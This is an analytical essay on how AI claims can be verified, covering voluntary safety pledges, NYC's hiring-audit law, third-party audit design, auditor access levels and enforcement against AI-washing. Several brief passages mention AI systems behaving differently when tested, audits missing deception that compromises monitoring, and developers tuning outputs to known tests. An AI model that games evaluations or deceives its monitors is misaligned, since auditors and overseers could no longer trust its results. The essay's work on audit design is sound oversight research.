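On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (which the White House now lists under SpaceX) signed a new set of promises. Amazon and Microsoft, which had signed an earlier set in 2023, did not sign this one. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, calls the document the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, calls it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, but both articles give the same date, companies and four steps.

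Each company should have internal controls that monitor what its models can do and stop them from breaking into other systems. An internal team and an independent external auditor should both check that these controls work. A committee of independent board members should receive all their reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

The accord's main advance over the companies' 2023 promises is the external auditor. In 2023 they promised outside testing of their models but no outside check on their own controls. The accord sets no penalty for breaking it. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies for policing themselves. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, quoted by Duball, argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks.

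The accord originally had no deadlines, but the signatories agreed to some at a meeting on 3 December. Stan (2026) sets them out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. An outsider could check whether a company has met some of these deadlines much more easily than others.

| Promise | Deadline | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| Form an internal team to monitor model safety | 31 December 2026 | Whether the company says it has one |
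| Hire an external auditor | 31 December 2026 | The auditor's name, if the company gives it |
| Announce a plan and timetable for technical controls | 31 December 2026 | The plan itself |
| Have minimum internal standards for the controls | 31 January 2027 | Nothing, unless the company publishes them |
| Aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance | 31 January 2027 | Very little, since a company that aimed and failed has kept its promise |

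None of these dates has passed, so it is too early to say whether the signatories are keeping their word. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. According to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report carried by The Jerusalem Post, the companies promised to have "minimum internal standards" in place, which suggests that each will set its own minimum.

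Wang and colleagues had recommended that future commitments be specific, fit the companies that make them, and let the public verify the results. The accord's promise to hire an auditor by December 31 is far more specific than a promise to empower a team. The accord is also better targeted, because it concerns companies that train and deploy the most advanced models, though Nvidia is better known for chips. But the public still can't verify the results, because the auditors report to the company's own board and neither the four steps nor the new deadlines include a public report. Wang and colleagues suggested that companies publish what they have done six months after making a commitment, which for this accord would be the end of March 2027.

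LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI were among those that accepted the Dumfries House Principles in December 2026. These ten principles for responsible development grew out of a meeting with King Charles III. A company can now point to several sets of promises with different signatories and wording and no common test. Buyers probably learn less from each additional pledge, as they do from each additional label when they don't know how strict the labels are.

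### A legal duty in New York City

If promises fail because nobody has to keep them, a law should work better. New York City's Local Law 144, in force for hiring software since July 2023, forbids employers to use an automated tool to select or rank candidates in the city unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. Employers must also post the audit results online and tell candidates that they use the tool.

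The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each race and sex. Suppose a tool recommends 200 of 1,000 men and 120 of 1,000 women. The selection rates are 20% and 12%, and the women's impact ratio is 12/20, or 0.6. The law sets no pass mark, so an employer may post that figure and keep using the tool. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the city's rules leave open whether the audit covers only the tool or the whole hiring decision. Two employers with the same ratio may therefore have measured different things.

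Few employers posted audit results or notices to candidates. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites a count of 19 published audits in the law's first six months. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had students search the websites of 391 employers. The students found audit results from 18 employers and notices from 13.

Those 391 employers may include many that broke the law and many that did not. The law covers a tool only if it largely replaces or strongly influences a human decision, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs does. An employer has nothing to post if it uses no such software or has decided that its recruiters make the real choice. A job applicant who finds no audit on the website therefore can't tell whether the employer broke the law. Wright and colleagues called the result "null compliance" because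 a missing notice doesn't show whether an employer complied.

The posted audits probably also make the results look too favorable. An employer that posted a ratio of 0.6 would give evidence to anyone who wanted to sue it for discrimination, so its lawyers might well prefer to risk a fine for posting nothing.

That risk has been small. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, and penalties start at $500 for a first violation, according to *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026). Each day of unlawful use is a separate violation, so a year of use, or 250 working days, could cost $125,000 even at $500 a day. If an audit cost $25,000, an employer that cared only about money would comply once the chance of being caught reached 20%.

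The state comptroller, who audits public bodies in New York, reported in December 2025 on the department's first two years of enforcement. The department had received two complaints. It had looked at 32 companies itself and found one case of non-compliance, but the comptroller's auditors examined the same 32 and found at least 17 possible cases. The auditors also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's helpline, and staff sent 75% of those calls to the wrong place.

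Relying on complaints to enforce this law was never likely to work, because candidates rejected by the software usually don't know it was used. They would have learned that from the notice the employer failed to give. USDA has the same problem with complaints about organic fraud, but it can also rely on yearly inspections and a public list of certified farms. New York has no list of employers that use hiring tools, so the department could not count how many should have posted an audit.

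Local Law 144 led some employers to publish figures that they probably would not have published voluntarily. But only 18 of 391 employers did so, which is low for a legal requirement. A compulsory AI label may therefore not bring compliance on its own. Someone also has to establish who is covered and check for missing disclosures.

### Whether scoring companies keeps them open

The fall in the index since 2024 could mean that companies voluntarily disclose less once attention moves elsewhere. A more hopeful reading is that public scores influence companies as long as someone keeps publishing them.

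The rise in scores from 2023 to 2024 is the best evidence for the hopeful reading. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* used the same 100 indicators as the first edition, six months later. Every company in both editions published something new, and companies released new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. Much of it appeared in reports they had written for the index, so it is hard to see what else could have prompted them. Some of the new answers were easy to give, since several companies merely clarified that they had not used human labour to create training data, but other answers revealed for the first time how much computing power companies had used.

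In 2023 the researchers searched for information themselves and then let companies dispute the scores. In 2024 they asked each company to write a full report and spent months discussing it with the staff. This put much more pressure on companies than a league table alone would, and that pressure may have been what worked.

By 2025, the share of contacted companies that agreed to write a report had fallen from 74% to 30%. The drop is partly because the researchers approached some new and perhaps less willing companies that year. But Anthropic and Mistral, which had taken part before, also left the work to the researchers. Neither suffered obvious commercial harm as a result.

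I think a third explanation, that developers disclose when their customers care, fits the pattern among companies better than either of these. The four that sell mainly to businesses (IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs and Amazon) averaged 68 in 2025, and the other nine averaged 29. A company buying a model for its own products may have to answer to regulators and its own clients, so it asks questions that someone using a chatbot at home does not. The five members of the Frontier Model Forum in the index all finished in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest this is because large developers want to avoid an embarrassing rank but gain little from a high one.

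Four companies is a small sample, and Amazon's 39 is below the overall average. IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs also compete less directly to build the most powerful models, so they may have fewer secrets that a rival would want. If so, they disclose more because they have less to lose, and customer pressure on OpenAI or Google would achieve less than these figures suggest.

A better-designed index could help settle the question. If the researchers kept 50 questions unchanged from year to year, they could compare scores directly and still use the other 50 for new topics. They could also randomly choose which companies to contact every six months and which every two years. If repeated scoring works, the first group should eventually score higher than the second.

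The index covers 13 large developers and will probably never include a small firm that sells loan software. No journalist will notice if that firm stops publishing its test results. The bank can apply some of the missing pressure by including its own questions in the tender and rejecting vendors who leave them blank or answer vaguely. The bank would still have to trust the specific answers unless the contract let somebody inspect the model.

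## Audits: who pays the auditor, what the auditor can see, and who checks again

A bank can write a right of inspection into its contract, but the inspection is of little use if the inspector wants to please the vendor. Most auditors and certifiers need the companies they judge to hire them again. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from factories in western India, most of them textile plants.

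### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to submit a yearly report by an outside auditor, who visits three times a year to measure pollutants in the wastewater and boiler smoke. The factory chooses and pays the auditor. The safeguards are strict on paper. An audit firm may not work for the same plant for more than three years in a row, its teams need scientific qualifications, and the regulator can strike off a firm that files a false report.

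A proper audit of a textile plant cost about $800 to carry out, yet plants paid $480 on average, and both plants and auditors said that a report could be bought for as little as $200. At those prices, some auditors cannot have been taking all the measurements.

In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) describe a two-year experiment they ran with the state's pollution regulator. It covered all 473 plants that needed such an audit in two industrial regions, and about half of them were randomly assigned to new rules.

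| | Usual arrangement | New arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Who picks the auditor | The plant | A lottery |
| Who pays | The plant, $480 on average | A central pool, at a flat $900 |
| Who checks the auditor | Hardly anyone | Independent engineers, who repeat a random 20% of readings without warning |
| Reward for accuracy | None | From the second year, $700 to $1,050 per audit, depending on how closely the auditor's readings match the engineers' |

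The engineers typically arrived about ten days after the auditor and measured the same pollutants at the same places. Near the end of the experiment, they also visited a sample of plants audited under the usual arrangement, so Duflo and colleagues could see how honest ordinary audits were.

Most of the dust and soot readings in those audits were false. The auditors reported 7% of their readings as above the legal limit, while the engineers found 59% above it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the engineers'. Auditors who made up readings apparently chose numbers that would pass without looking too good.

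Across all pollutants, about 44% of the engineers' readings at these plants exceeded the limit, and the auditors had recorded roughly two-thirds of those violations as passes. The new arrangement cut false passes by about 80%, to roughly one violation in seven. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once and reported more violations under the new ones, so the improvement didn't come from hiring more honest people.

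Plants also polluted less once auditors reported accurately. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a page by J-PAL, the research network to which the four economists belong, puts the reduction in air and water pollutants at 28%. In the original article, nearly all of the reduction is in water pollution, and the change in air pollution is too small to distinguish from chance. The 0.21 estimate also depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants under the old rules. Limiting the influence of the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14, though Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

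The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts in pollution. Accurate reports changed behaviour only where the regulator was likely to act on them. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the power in more than 70% of cases where a plant exceeded a limit tenfold, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than 50% over.

Because every plant in the new arrangement got the whole package, the experiment cannot show which part caused the improvement. Two comparisons, neither of them randomised, offer some clues. Reported pollution had been falling steadily at these plants, then jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that auditors had still been understating pollution. At plants under the old rules, auditors were more accurate when the engineers had recently rechecked one of their clients. Duflo and colleagues think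 the parts support one another, since a flat fee without a lottery would leave plants free to shop for a lenient auditor, and a higher fee without rechecks would pay auditors more for the same invented numbers.

The estimated cost was about $1,300 per plant, including the pollution-control equipment that plants installed, and the benefits were very tentatively estimated at $7,300. Two years may have been too short for auditors and engineers to start colluding. According to 3ie (2019), a funder of the study, the regulator approved random allocation, a set fee and rechecks for the whole scheme in 2012 and introduced them in January 2015. 3ie does not list the accuracy bonus among the changes. Software now assigns the auditors, so officials have no say in who audits whom.

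### Who pays, who returns and who has had training

In 2012 a fire killed hundreds of workers at a factory in Pakistan, weeks after auditors had certified it under a respected labour standard. Locked exits and barred windows, which the standard forbids, trapped some of the workers. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) uses the case to introduce a study of what influences the auditors who check working conditions for Western brands.

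One study analysed 16,795 audits that one large company carried out at 5,819 factories in 66 countries. It compared audits of the same factory, so lasting differences between factories do not distort the results. The average audit recorded 6.5 violations.

| Feature of the audit | Violations recorded |
|---|---|
| The factory or its agent pays, instead of the brand | 8% fewer |
| The team includes someone who has audited the factory before | 4% fewer |
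| The best-trained member has taken one more training course | 0.14 more |
| The team includes both men and women, instead of only men | 7% more |
| The visit is unannounced | Slightly more, but within the range of chance |

Nobody went back to these factories to check the true number of violations, so a longer list could mean that the auditor was more perceptive or just fussier. The company also assigned its staff by language and availability rather than at random. Still, it is hard to think of an innocent reason why auditors would report fewer violations at the same factory in years when the factory pays for the audit.

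The 8% is much smaller than the 80% in Gujarat, but the two studies measured different things and looked at different changes. In the factory audits, the brand nearly always decided which suppliers to audit, and the same large firm did the work regardless of who paid. In Gujarat, the choice of auditor, the fee, the checking and the reward all changed together. An AI scheme that changed only who paid the auditor would probably see an improvement closer to 8%.

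The weak result for unannounced visits is a little surprising, since the American organic rules now require them. Perhaps advance notice makes little difference because a factory cannot add a fire exit in the few weeks before an announced audit. A software vendor can swap models in seconds, so unannounced audits should matter more for AI.

### What outputs, internals and records can show

Even an honest auditor will get things wrong if they see too little. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) describe different kinds of access an auditor can have. With black-box access, the auditor can send the system inputs and read its outputs. White-box access lets the auditor inspect and change the learned numbers inside the model. Grey-box access falls between the two. "Outside-the-box" access covers the company's records, such as training data,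 source code and the results of internal tests.

Casper and colleagues argue that outputs alone are a poor basis for an audit. A system can accept far more inputs than anyone could try, so the verdict depends on which ones the auditor chooses. A developer who knows the tests can also adjust the answers to those questions and leave the fault in place. An auditor who sees only outputs also cannot examine the parts of a product separately, for instance to check whether a filter is hiding what the model would otherwise do.

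*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* argues for black-box access as the minimum for any audit. Such access provides evidence about what the particular system does, regardless of what is inside it, and exposes fewer secrets. The two arguments are compatible because neither paper claims that outputs are useless or always enough, and how much an auditor needs to see depends on the claim being checked.

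| Claim | Least access that can test it |
|---|---|
| The printed reasons include every input that cost the applicant 10 points or more | Outputs, plus a complete list of the inputs |
| The reasons depend on what the model learned | Internals, or a way to run the auditor's program on them |
| The bank is using the version that the auditor tested | Outputs from the bank's live system and from the tested copy |
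| The vendor left postcodes out of the training data | Company records |
| The documentation sheet reports every test the vendor ran | Company records and interviews with staff |
| This is the complete reason for a large network's decision | No access is enough with current methods |

In "Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits", Casper and colleagues warn that methods that produce explanations from a model's outputs alone are often unreliable. An auditor with only black-box access can more easily check a reason the vendor has already printed, by changing the facts in an application and seeing whether the decision changes.

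The bank can supply some of the evidence itself. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), which concerns investigations after something has gone wrong, classifies investigators by the material they hold. A company using someone else's model typically has the logs and the instructions given to the model, but not the model's internals. An outside regulator who arrives later typically has only inputs and outputs, and needs the model owner's cooperation to get more. The bank's logs show the scores and reasons that real applicants received, and the vendor cannot edit them before the auditor sees them.

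The term "grey-box" can also mislead anyone reading a certificate, because its meaning varies between papers. In *AI Forensics*, "grey-box" access means access to the logs and settings of a system in use. In Casper and colleagues' paper and in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), it means a partial view of the model's internals. Two certificates could both mention a "grey-box audit" even though the auditors saw different things. A label should therefore say in ordinary words what the auditor saw.

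### Trade secrets and stolen models

Vendors have good reasons to resist inspection, including the risk that someone steals the model. *Expanding External Access* points out that even partial access may reveal how a developer designed its model. An auditor who works for several rivals could carry ideas from one to another. If loan software leaked, applicants might learn which answers raise their score.

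In 2021, while lobbying the European Union over its AI Act, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to its source code. Casper and colleagues call the claim unsubstantiated.

An auditor can often test a model's internals without taking a copy. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (2025) describes "de facto white-box" access, in which outsiders run whatever tests they like on a model but cannot copy it. For the scrambling test described earlier, the auditor could send the vendor a program that counts how many printed reasons stay the same, and the vendor would send back only the count. Because the vendor might run the program on a different model, it would first have to calculate the fingerprint of the model's file while the auditor watched.

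*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for inspecting the companies that build the most advanced models, describes how other industries protect sensitive information during reviews. Auditors can work on the company's premises, on computers that the company monitors, under confidentiality agreements with penalties for leaks. When one company considers buying another, a "clean team" that takes no part in business decisions often reads the sensitive files. An auditor could use a similar team to examine a model and report only the findings.

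The auditor has to keep its test applications secret too, because a vendor that sees them can prepare for them next time. Secure hardware may protect both sides by running the tests on the vendor's model without showing the model to the auditor or the tests to the vendor. As of January 2026, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute had tried this only on small systems that were not in commercial use. Loan software is usually small as well, so the method may be ready for the bank before it is ready for the largest language models.

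Some vendors will still refuse auditors' requests. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors count an unjustified refusal against the company, as financial auditors already do. Without that rule, vendors with the most to hide would benefit most from claiming trade secrecy.

### The market for AI audits

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) describes a British industry of more than 524 companies that help others show their AI is trustworthy. The industry added about £1 billion to the economy in 2024. The roadmap says this could exceed £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to AI adoption come down, which would require growth of about 30% a year for eleven years. Independent firms that check other companies' systems make up a relatively small part of the market, and the roadmap aims to help them grow. It presents AI assurance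 as a source of economic growth as well as of trust. But growth alone would not show that audits are rigorous, because a market for lenient auditors can also grow quickly.

Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people worldwide work full-time on independent safety assessments of the most advanced models. Most assessments take place under confidential contracts that the developer and the assessor negotiate case by case, and an assessor who publishes embarrassing findings may not get access to the next model. Demand for auditors should rise soon because the signatories of the September 2026 White House accord have promised to hire external auditors by the end of the year.

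Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, so that readers can tell how much an audit proves.

| Level | What the auditor gets | Rough cost | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A few weeks or months with one system, mostly its outputs, and some private documents | $300,000 to $600,000 | Any deliberate concealment |
| 2 | Months of access to some internals, internal records and staff | $1 million or more | Sophisticated fraud, and problems in anything not sampled |
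| 3 | Several years of access to everything, with constant monitoring | Several million dollars a year | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| 4 | All of that, plus checks on the hardware and surprise inspections | Several million dollars a year | Evasion techniques that nobody has thought of |

In January 2026, they thought only the lowest level was achievable. They expected the next level to become feasible by the middle of the year and called the top level infeasible for now. Their cost figures are loose guesses. Several of the contributors work for organisations that assess AI systems, such as METR and Apollo Research, so they stand to benefit if auditing grows. The contributors are nevertheless frank about how little a cheap audit can establish.

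They want the auditor's payment never to depend on the verdict, but say this is not enough, since an auditor may still hope for repeat business. They list other possible payers, including insurers, a fund run by a regulator and a levy on the whole industry, but do not choose among them because there is so little evidence. Their framework requires payment from someone other than the audited company only from level 3 upwards. The Gujarat results suggest that this requirement should start at a lower level. Auditors there only made short visits and took a few measurements, yet the usual arrangement corrupted even these modest audits. At level 1, where the auditor takes most of the company's statements on trust, a wish to please the client could do at least as much damage.

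As with older labels, companies pay for their own AI labels. A vendor that wants ISO/IEC 42001 certification hires a company that sells it, and a product's owner pays IEEE to list the product. Duflo and colleagues wrote in 2013 that they knew of no market in which the audited party did not hire its auditor directly. Gujarat's scheme has since become an exception, which shows that a government can run an audit scheme without direct hiring.

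### A worked design for an explainability label

Suppose a group of banks sets up a label for loan software whose printed reasons for a refusal include every input that lowered the applicant's score by 10 points or more. Fifty products apply. To pass, a product can have no more than 20 omissions in 3,000 refusals, as suggested earlier. The prices below are illustrative.

A vendor first pays a flat fee into a common pool. It lists every input the software uses, names the banks that use it, and deposits a copy of the model and its settings in a secure testing environment. A lottery then picks one of several approved audit firms, excluding any that have financial ties to the vendor or audited the same product the year before. The vendor cannot refuse the chosen firm, so auditors cannot win work by being known as lenient.

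The auditor runs the main test on the deposited copy. With 20 inputs, changing each one alone and then every pair together takes 210 runs per refusal, or 630,000 in all. Sending that many applications through a bank would alert the vendor, so the auditor sends only 500 through a bank's ordinary account and compares the scores and reasons with those from the deposited copy. If the live software treated even 1% of applicants differently, the chance that all 500 would match is less than 1%. Some AI systems behave differently when they are being tested, which is another reason to make these applications look ordinary. If the software's answers vary from run to run, the auditor would need to compare averages instead.

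A second firm, also drawn by lottery, repeats one audit in five from scratch. In Gujarat, pollution could change in the ten days between the auditor's visit and the engineers', but a deposited model stays the same. If two firms run identical applications through it and get different counts, one of them has made a mistake or lied. The scheme pays the more accurate firms a bonus. It also submits five invented products a year with deliberately false printed reasons. An auditor who catches only 55% of such products would still catch all five about one year in twenty, so one perfect year is not strong evidence. After four years and 20 products without a miss, a catch rate much below 86% would be hard to believe.

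Each year the scheme also draws ten of the 50 products and rechecks them without warning. It compares the live version of each with the deposited copy and reruns the main test on fresh applications. If the versions do not match, the scheme suspends the label until the vendor hands over the software that the bank is using.

In the earlier example, where the label was worth €100,000 and the fine was €500,000, deterring a vendor who could not meet the criteria required a 16.7% chance of detection. If a product has a one-in-five chance of being rechecked, and the test fails an unacceptable product 96% of the time, the chance of detection is about 19%. The test also wrongly fails an acceptable product 8% of the time, so the scheme runs it again on new applications before it punishes anyone. Requiring two failures lowers the chance of detection only to about 18%, and an acceptable product has less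 than a 1% chance of failing both tests.

The vendor has to submit every new version of the model or its settings before releasing it. Brundage and colleagues want certificates to lapse when something important changes, but note that there is no agreement on what counts as important. For a small model, the scheme can avoid the question by rerunning the automated test after every change. At 100 runs a second, 630,000 runs take less than two hours. The vendor can release urgent security fixes immediately, with a note on the register that the test is pending. If the software relies on another company's model, the scheme can resend the same few applications every week to catch changes that the vendor has not noticed.

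The public register lists each product's version, its auditor, what the auditor saw and the date of the last check. It also lists failures, including those of first-time applicants, and any correction the vendor has made. A bank manager can then tell a product that never applied from one that applied and failed.

| Yearly cost for 50 products | Amount |
|---|---|
| 50 full audits at €20,000 | €1,000,000 |
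| 10 repeat audits by a second firm | €200,000 |
| 10 unannounced rechecks at €8,000 | €80,000 |
| 300 tests of updated versions at €500 | €150,000 |
| 5 invented products at €30,000, including their audits | €150,000 |
| Staff, lottery and register | €220,000 |
| Total | €1,800,000 |

That comes to €36,000 per product. An honest vendor in the example had €40,000 left after meeting the criteria, so the fee leaves it with €4,000. This makes the second test before any penalty essential, because with only one test, the risk of a mistaken penalty would cost the vendor €9,600 a year on average, more than it has left. The second test reduces that cost to about €800.

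The invented products, the staff and the register cost the same however many vendors join, so with fewer than 33 products the fee would rise above €40,000 and honest vendors would leave. A flat fee also burdens the smallest firms most, and a charge based on sales would ease that burden. Software built on a large language model would cost more to test. At one cent a run, checking each update would cost €6,300 instead of €500, and six updates a year would almost double the fee. The scheme could use a smaller sample for minor updates to such products, but it would then miss more faults.

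When the tests are automatic, delay is easier to limit than cost. The first audit is slow because people must read the list of inputs and look for missing ones, and disputes over failures also take time. Even a two-hour test would irritate a vendor that releases a new version every day, but a bank may not want its lending rules to change that often.

The hardest problem is that vendors can leave. A court had made audits compulsory for Gujarat's plants, so they had no softer scheme to join. Even so, about three in ten filed no report in a typical year. Some had closed or disputed that the rule covered them, and the dirtiest plants may have been the most likely not to file. A vendor that dislikes the lottery can buy another seal that lets it choose its own auditor. The design therefore depends on whether the banks that set it up refuse to buy loan software without this label, which would force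 vendors to accept the lottery. If the banks treat every seal as equally good, the strictest scheme will lose its applicants first.

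## Enforcement: what happens to companies that make false claims

A vendor that avoids the banks' strict label can still call its product "explainable" in a brochure. The certifier has no label to withdraw, so the consequences of a false claim depend on the law and on who enforces it. The EU has just tightened its rules on green claims, and American regulators have acted against several companies that exaggerated what their AI could do.

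### The new EU law on green claims

Directive 2024/825 has applied since 27 September 2026. Before then, an authority that objected to the word "eco-friendly" generally had to show that the word misled the average consumer and was likely to affect a purchase. The directive adds several practices to a blacklist, and an authority only has to show that a company engaged in one of them.

One blacklisted practice is making a generic environmental claim, such as "green", without being able to demonstrate "recognised excellent environmental performance". According to the European Commission's *Questions & Answers* (2026), the product must hold the EU Ecolabel or an officially recognised label such as Germany's Blue Angel, or reach the top level under another EU law, such as the one on energy labels. The proof must also match the claim, so a company can't call a product "biodegradable" based on the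 EU Ecolabel if the criteria for that product don't cover biodegradability.

A company can also avoid the ban by being specific. "Climate-friendly packaging" is a generic claim, but "all the energy used to make this packaging came from renewable sources" is specific. The details must appear clearly on the same package, web page or advertisement as the claim. An authority can still challenge a false specific claim under the ordinary rules.

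Companies may now display a sustainability label on consumer products only if a public authority created it or it is based on a certification scheme. The scheme must publish its criteria, admit any company that meets them, and have an independent third party monitor compliance. But the Commission's conditions don't cover who pays the monitor, so the payment arrangement that corrupted pollution audits in Gujarat may well remain legal.

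The directive also bans claims that a product is carbon neutral because the company bought offsets, however good the offsets are. Few carbon credits seem to represent real reductions, and the ban means authorities don't have to argue over each offset project.

Copying these rules exactly for AI would not protect the bank manager, because they cover only sales to consumers. National governments can choose to extend them to business buyers. Some AI seals on consumer products may already fall under the directive, since its definition of a sustainability label includes marks that promote a product's social characteristics, such as equal treatment. A "trustworthy AI" seal that advertises fairness could arguably qualify, though one that advertises only explanations fits the definition less well.

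Ten weeks is too short to tell whether the directive has reduced greenwashing. The European Environmental Bureau, a network of campaign groups, complained in a press release that too many governments were late in adopting it (*New EU greenwashing law makes sustainable shopping easier*). In Germany, the campaign group Deutsche Umwelthilfe promised to keep spot-checking companies and to take legal action over breaches (*DUH begrüßt neue EU-Richtlinie EmpCo gegen Greenwashing*). Such groups could make false claims more likely to be detected, even if regulators' budgets don't grow.

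### Checking claims before anyone sees them

Under Directive 2024/825, a company can publish a claim first and produce its evidence when somebody objects. According to the European Parliament's *Substantiating and communicating green claims*, the Green Claims Directive would have required an accredited independent body to verify environmental claims before companies used them.

The European Parliament backed the proposed Green Claims Directive in March 2024 by 467 votes to 65. On 20 June 2025 the Commission announced that it intended to withdraw the proposal, and the final round of talks, due three days later, did not take place. *The EU Green Claims Directive*, by the law firm CMS, reports that Italy had stopped supporting the proposal, which gave opponents enough votes to block it, and that the Commission's president later denied any intention to withdraw it. *New EU Anti-Greenwashing Rules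 Enter into Force* (Segal, 2026) attributes the pause to worries about small businesses and reports no progress by late September 2026.

Gros (2026), in *Brussels has a one-legged plan to fight greenwashing*, argues that companies may no longer make unfounded claims but have no clear way to prove that their claims are true. This seems a little harsh for generic words, which companies can still support with the EU Ecolabel, but it is fair for specific claims, for which there may be no recognised label.

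Verifying every claim in advance, instead of checking only a few, would greatly increase the chance of catching a false one. But honest companies would have to pay for a check each time they made a new claim, which is why national governments wanted to exempt simpler claims. The cost would be a greater problem for AI, since a vendor that updates its model every month would need its claim verified twelve times a year.

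### The British regulator's power to fine

Since April 2025 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has been able to decide for itself whether a company has broken consumer law. White & Case's *Hidden fees, real consequences* explains that the CMA can fine companies and order refunds without going to court. The maximum fine is 10% of a company's worldwide turnover. The CMA still has to establish that the company broke the law, but a company that disagrees must now challenge the decision in court.

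The CMA also expects companies to check green claims that they repeat. According to White & Case, guidance from January 2026 requires a retailer to take "reasonable steps" to verify its supplier's claims, and those steps depend on the claim, the available evidence and the retailer's resources. A similar rule for AI would apply to a loan-software vendor that repeats a model developer's claims, and to a bank that tells its customers the software is explainable.

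| Law | What the company must have | When it must have it |
|---|---|---|
| EU consumer law before September 2026 | Evidence for its factual claims | When an authority asks |
| Directive 2024/825 | Recognised performance for a generic claim, or a qualifying scheme for a label | When an authority asks, with no need to show that buyers were misled |
| Green Claims Directive (stalled) | Verification by an accredited body | Before publishing the claim |
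| UK guidance on green claims | Reasonable checks on what suppliers say | Before repeating the claim |

The CMA has used its new powers quickly, though not yet against greenwashing. In April 2026 it fined driving schools owned by the AA, a motoring association, £4.2 million for adding fees late in the booking process, and ordered more than £760,000 in refunds. The investigation had opened only five months earlier (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). In *Direct consumer enforcement*, Cochrane (2026) counts 20 investigations under the new powers, with seven settlements and over £11.8 million in fines since April. The cases Cochrane describes mostly concern prices, reviews and subscriptions, and none is about a green claim.

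The ASA, the advertising regulator, has handled most cases about green advertisements. It can have an advertisement withdrawn but cannot fine the advertiser. In June 2026 it banned advertisements by Adidas, Calvin Klein and Uniqlo (Armstrong, 2026, *Adidas, Calvin Klein and Uniqlo ads banned over greenwashing*). Such a ban embarrasses a famous brand, but it would worry a small software vendor much less.

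The CMA's methods may matter as much as its fines. Osborne Clarke's *CMA issues first fines under its new UK direct consumer enforcement powers* (2026) reports that the CMA used AI agents to go through online purchases as customers would, which led to fines for three businesses. Agents can detect hidden fees this way because the fees eventually appear on the screen. They could also find every brochure that describes software as "explainable", but they could not identify the false claims without access to the software.

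### AI claims that brought sanctions

American authorities have relied on existing laws against deceiving investors and customers. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates investment firms, brought its first AI-washing cases in March 2024. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, started a series of cases called Operation AI Comply that September, and Texas settled with a healthcare company the same month.

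| Company | Claim | What the authorities alleged | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphia (SEC, 2024) | Clients' data fed a machine-learning model that helped choose investments | Delphia had no such system | $225,000 |
| Global Predictions (SEC, 2024) | It was the "first regulated AI financial advisor" | It could not support the claim | $175,000 |
| Pieces Technologies (Texas, 2024) | Its software made fewer than one severe error per 100,000 | The figure was probably inaccurate | No fine; five years of duties to disclose |
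| Workado (FTC, 2025) | Its detector identified AI-written text with 98% accuracy | An independent test found 53% accuracy on general text | No fine; a ban on accuracy claims without evidence |

Delphia admitted to SEC examiners in 2021 that it had never used clients' data in this way, but it kept making the claim. The SEC therefore did not need to understand a complicated model to win. Both advisers settled without admitting or denying the findings, and EconoTimes' *SEC Enforcement Chief Says AI Disclosures Could Trigger Action* puts their combined penalties at $400,000.

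According to the FTC, Workado's detector did little better than chance on general text because the company had tuned its model for academic writing. The FTC didn't fine Workado because it generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive claim that breaks no specific rule. It can obtain an order against the company and, if the company violates that order, seek a penalty of up to $53,088 per violation (as of 2025). A company in Workado's position therefore risks little the first time beyond legal fees, embarrassment and lost sales.

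The Pieces case is closest to the bank's situation because the buyers were organisations. At least four Texas hospitals used the company's software to summarise patients' records. Under the settlement, Pieces must either explain what any accuracy figure in its marketing means and how it calculated the figure, or have an independent auditor assess the product. It must also tell customers about the product's known limits. Pieces denied wrongdoing and maintained that its error rate was accurate.

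People who deceive investors can face much harsher consequences, including criminal charges. *Criminally Overhyped* (Hodge, 2026) describes the case of Nate, a shopping app whose founder allegedly raised more than $40 million by claiming that AI completed its purchases automatically. Workers at a call centre in the Philippines were processing many of them by hand. Prosecutors charged the founder with fraud in 2025. An investor who loses money can show prosecutors a clear loss, which a bank whose loan software prints false reasons may not be able to do.

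### No case about the word "explainable"

No regulator or court appears to have penalised a company for falsely calling an AI system explainable, interpretable or transparent. In each of the cases above, the authorities could check the claim against a number, the absence of the claimed system, or people doing the work attributed to AI. It is harder to check whether the reasons printed for a loan model's decision are the ones that produced it.

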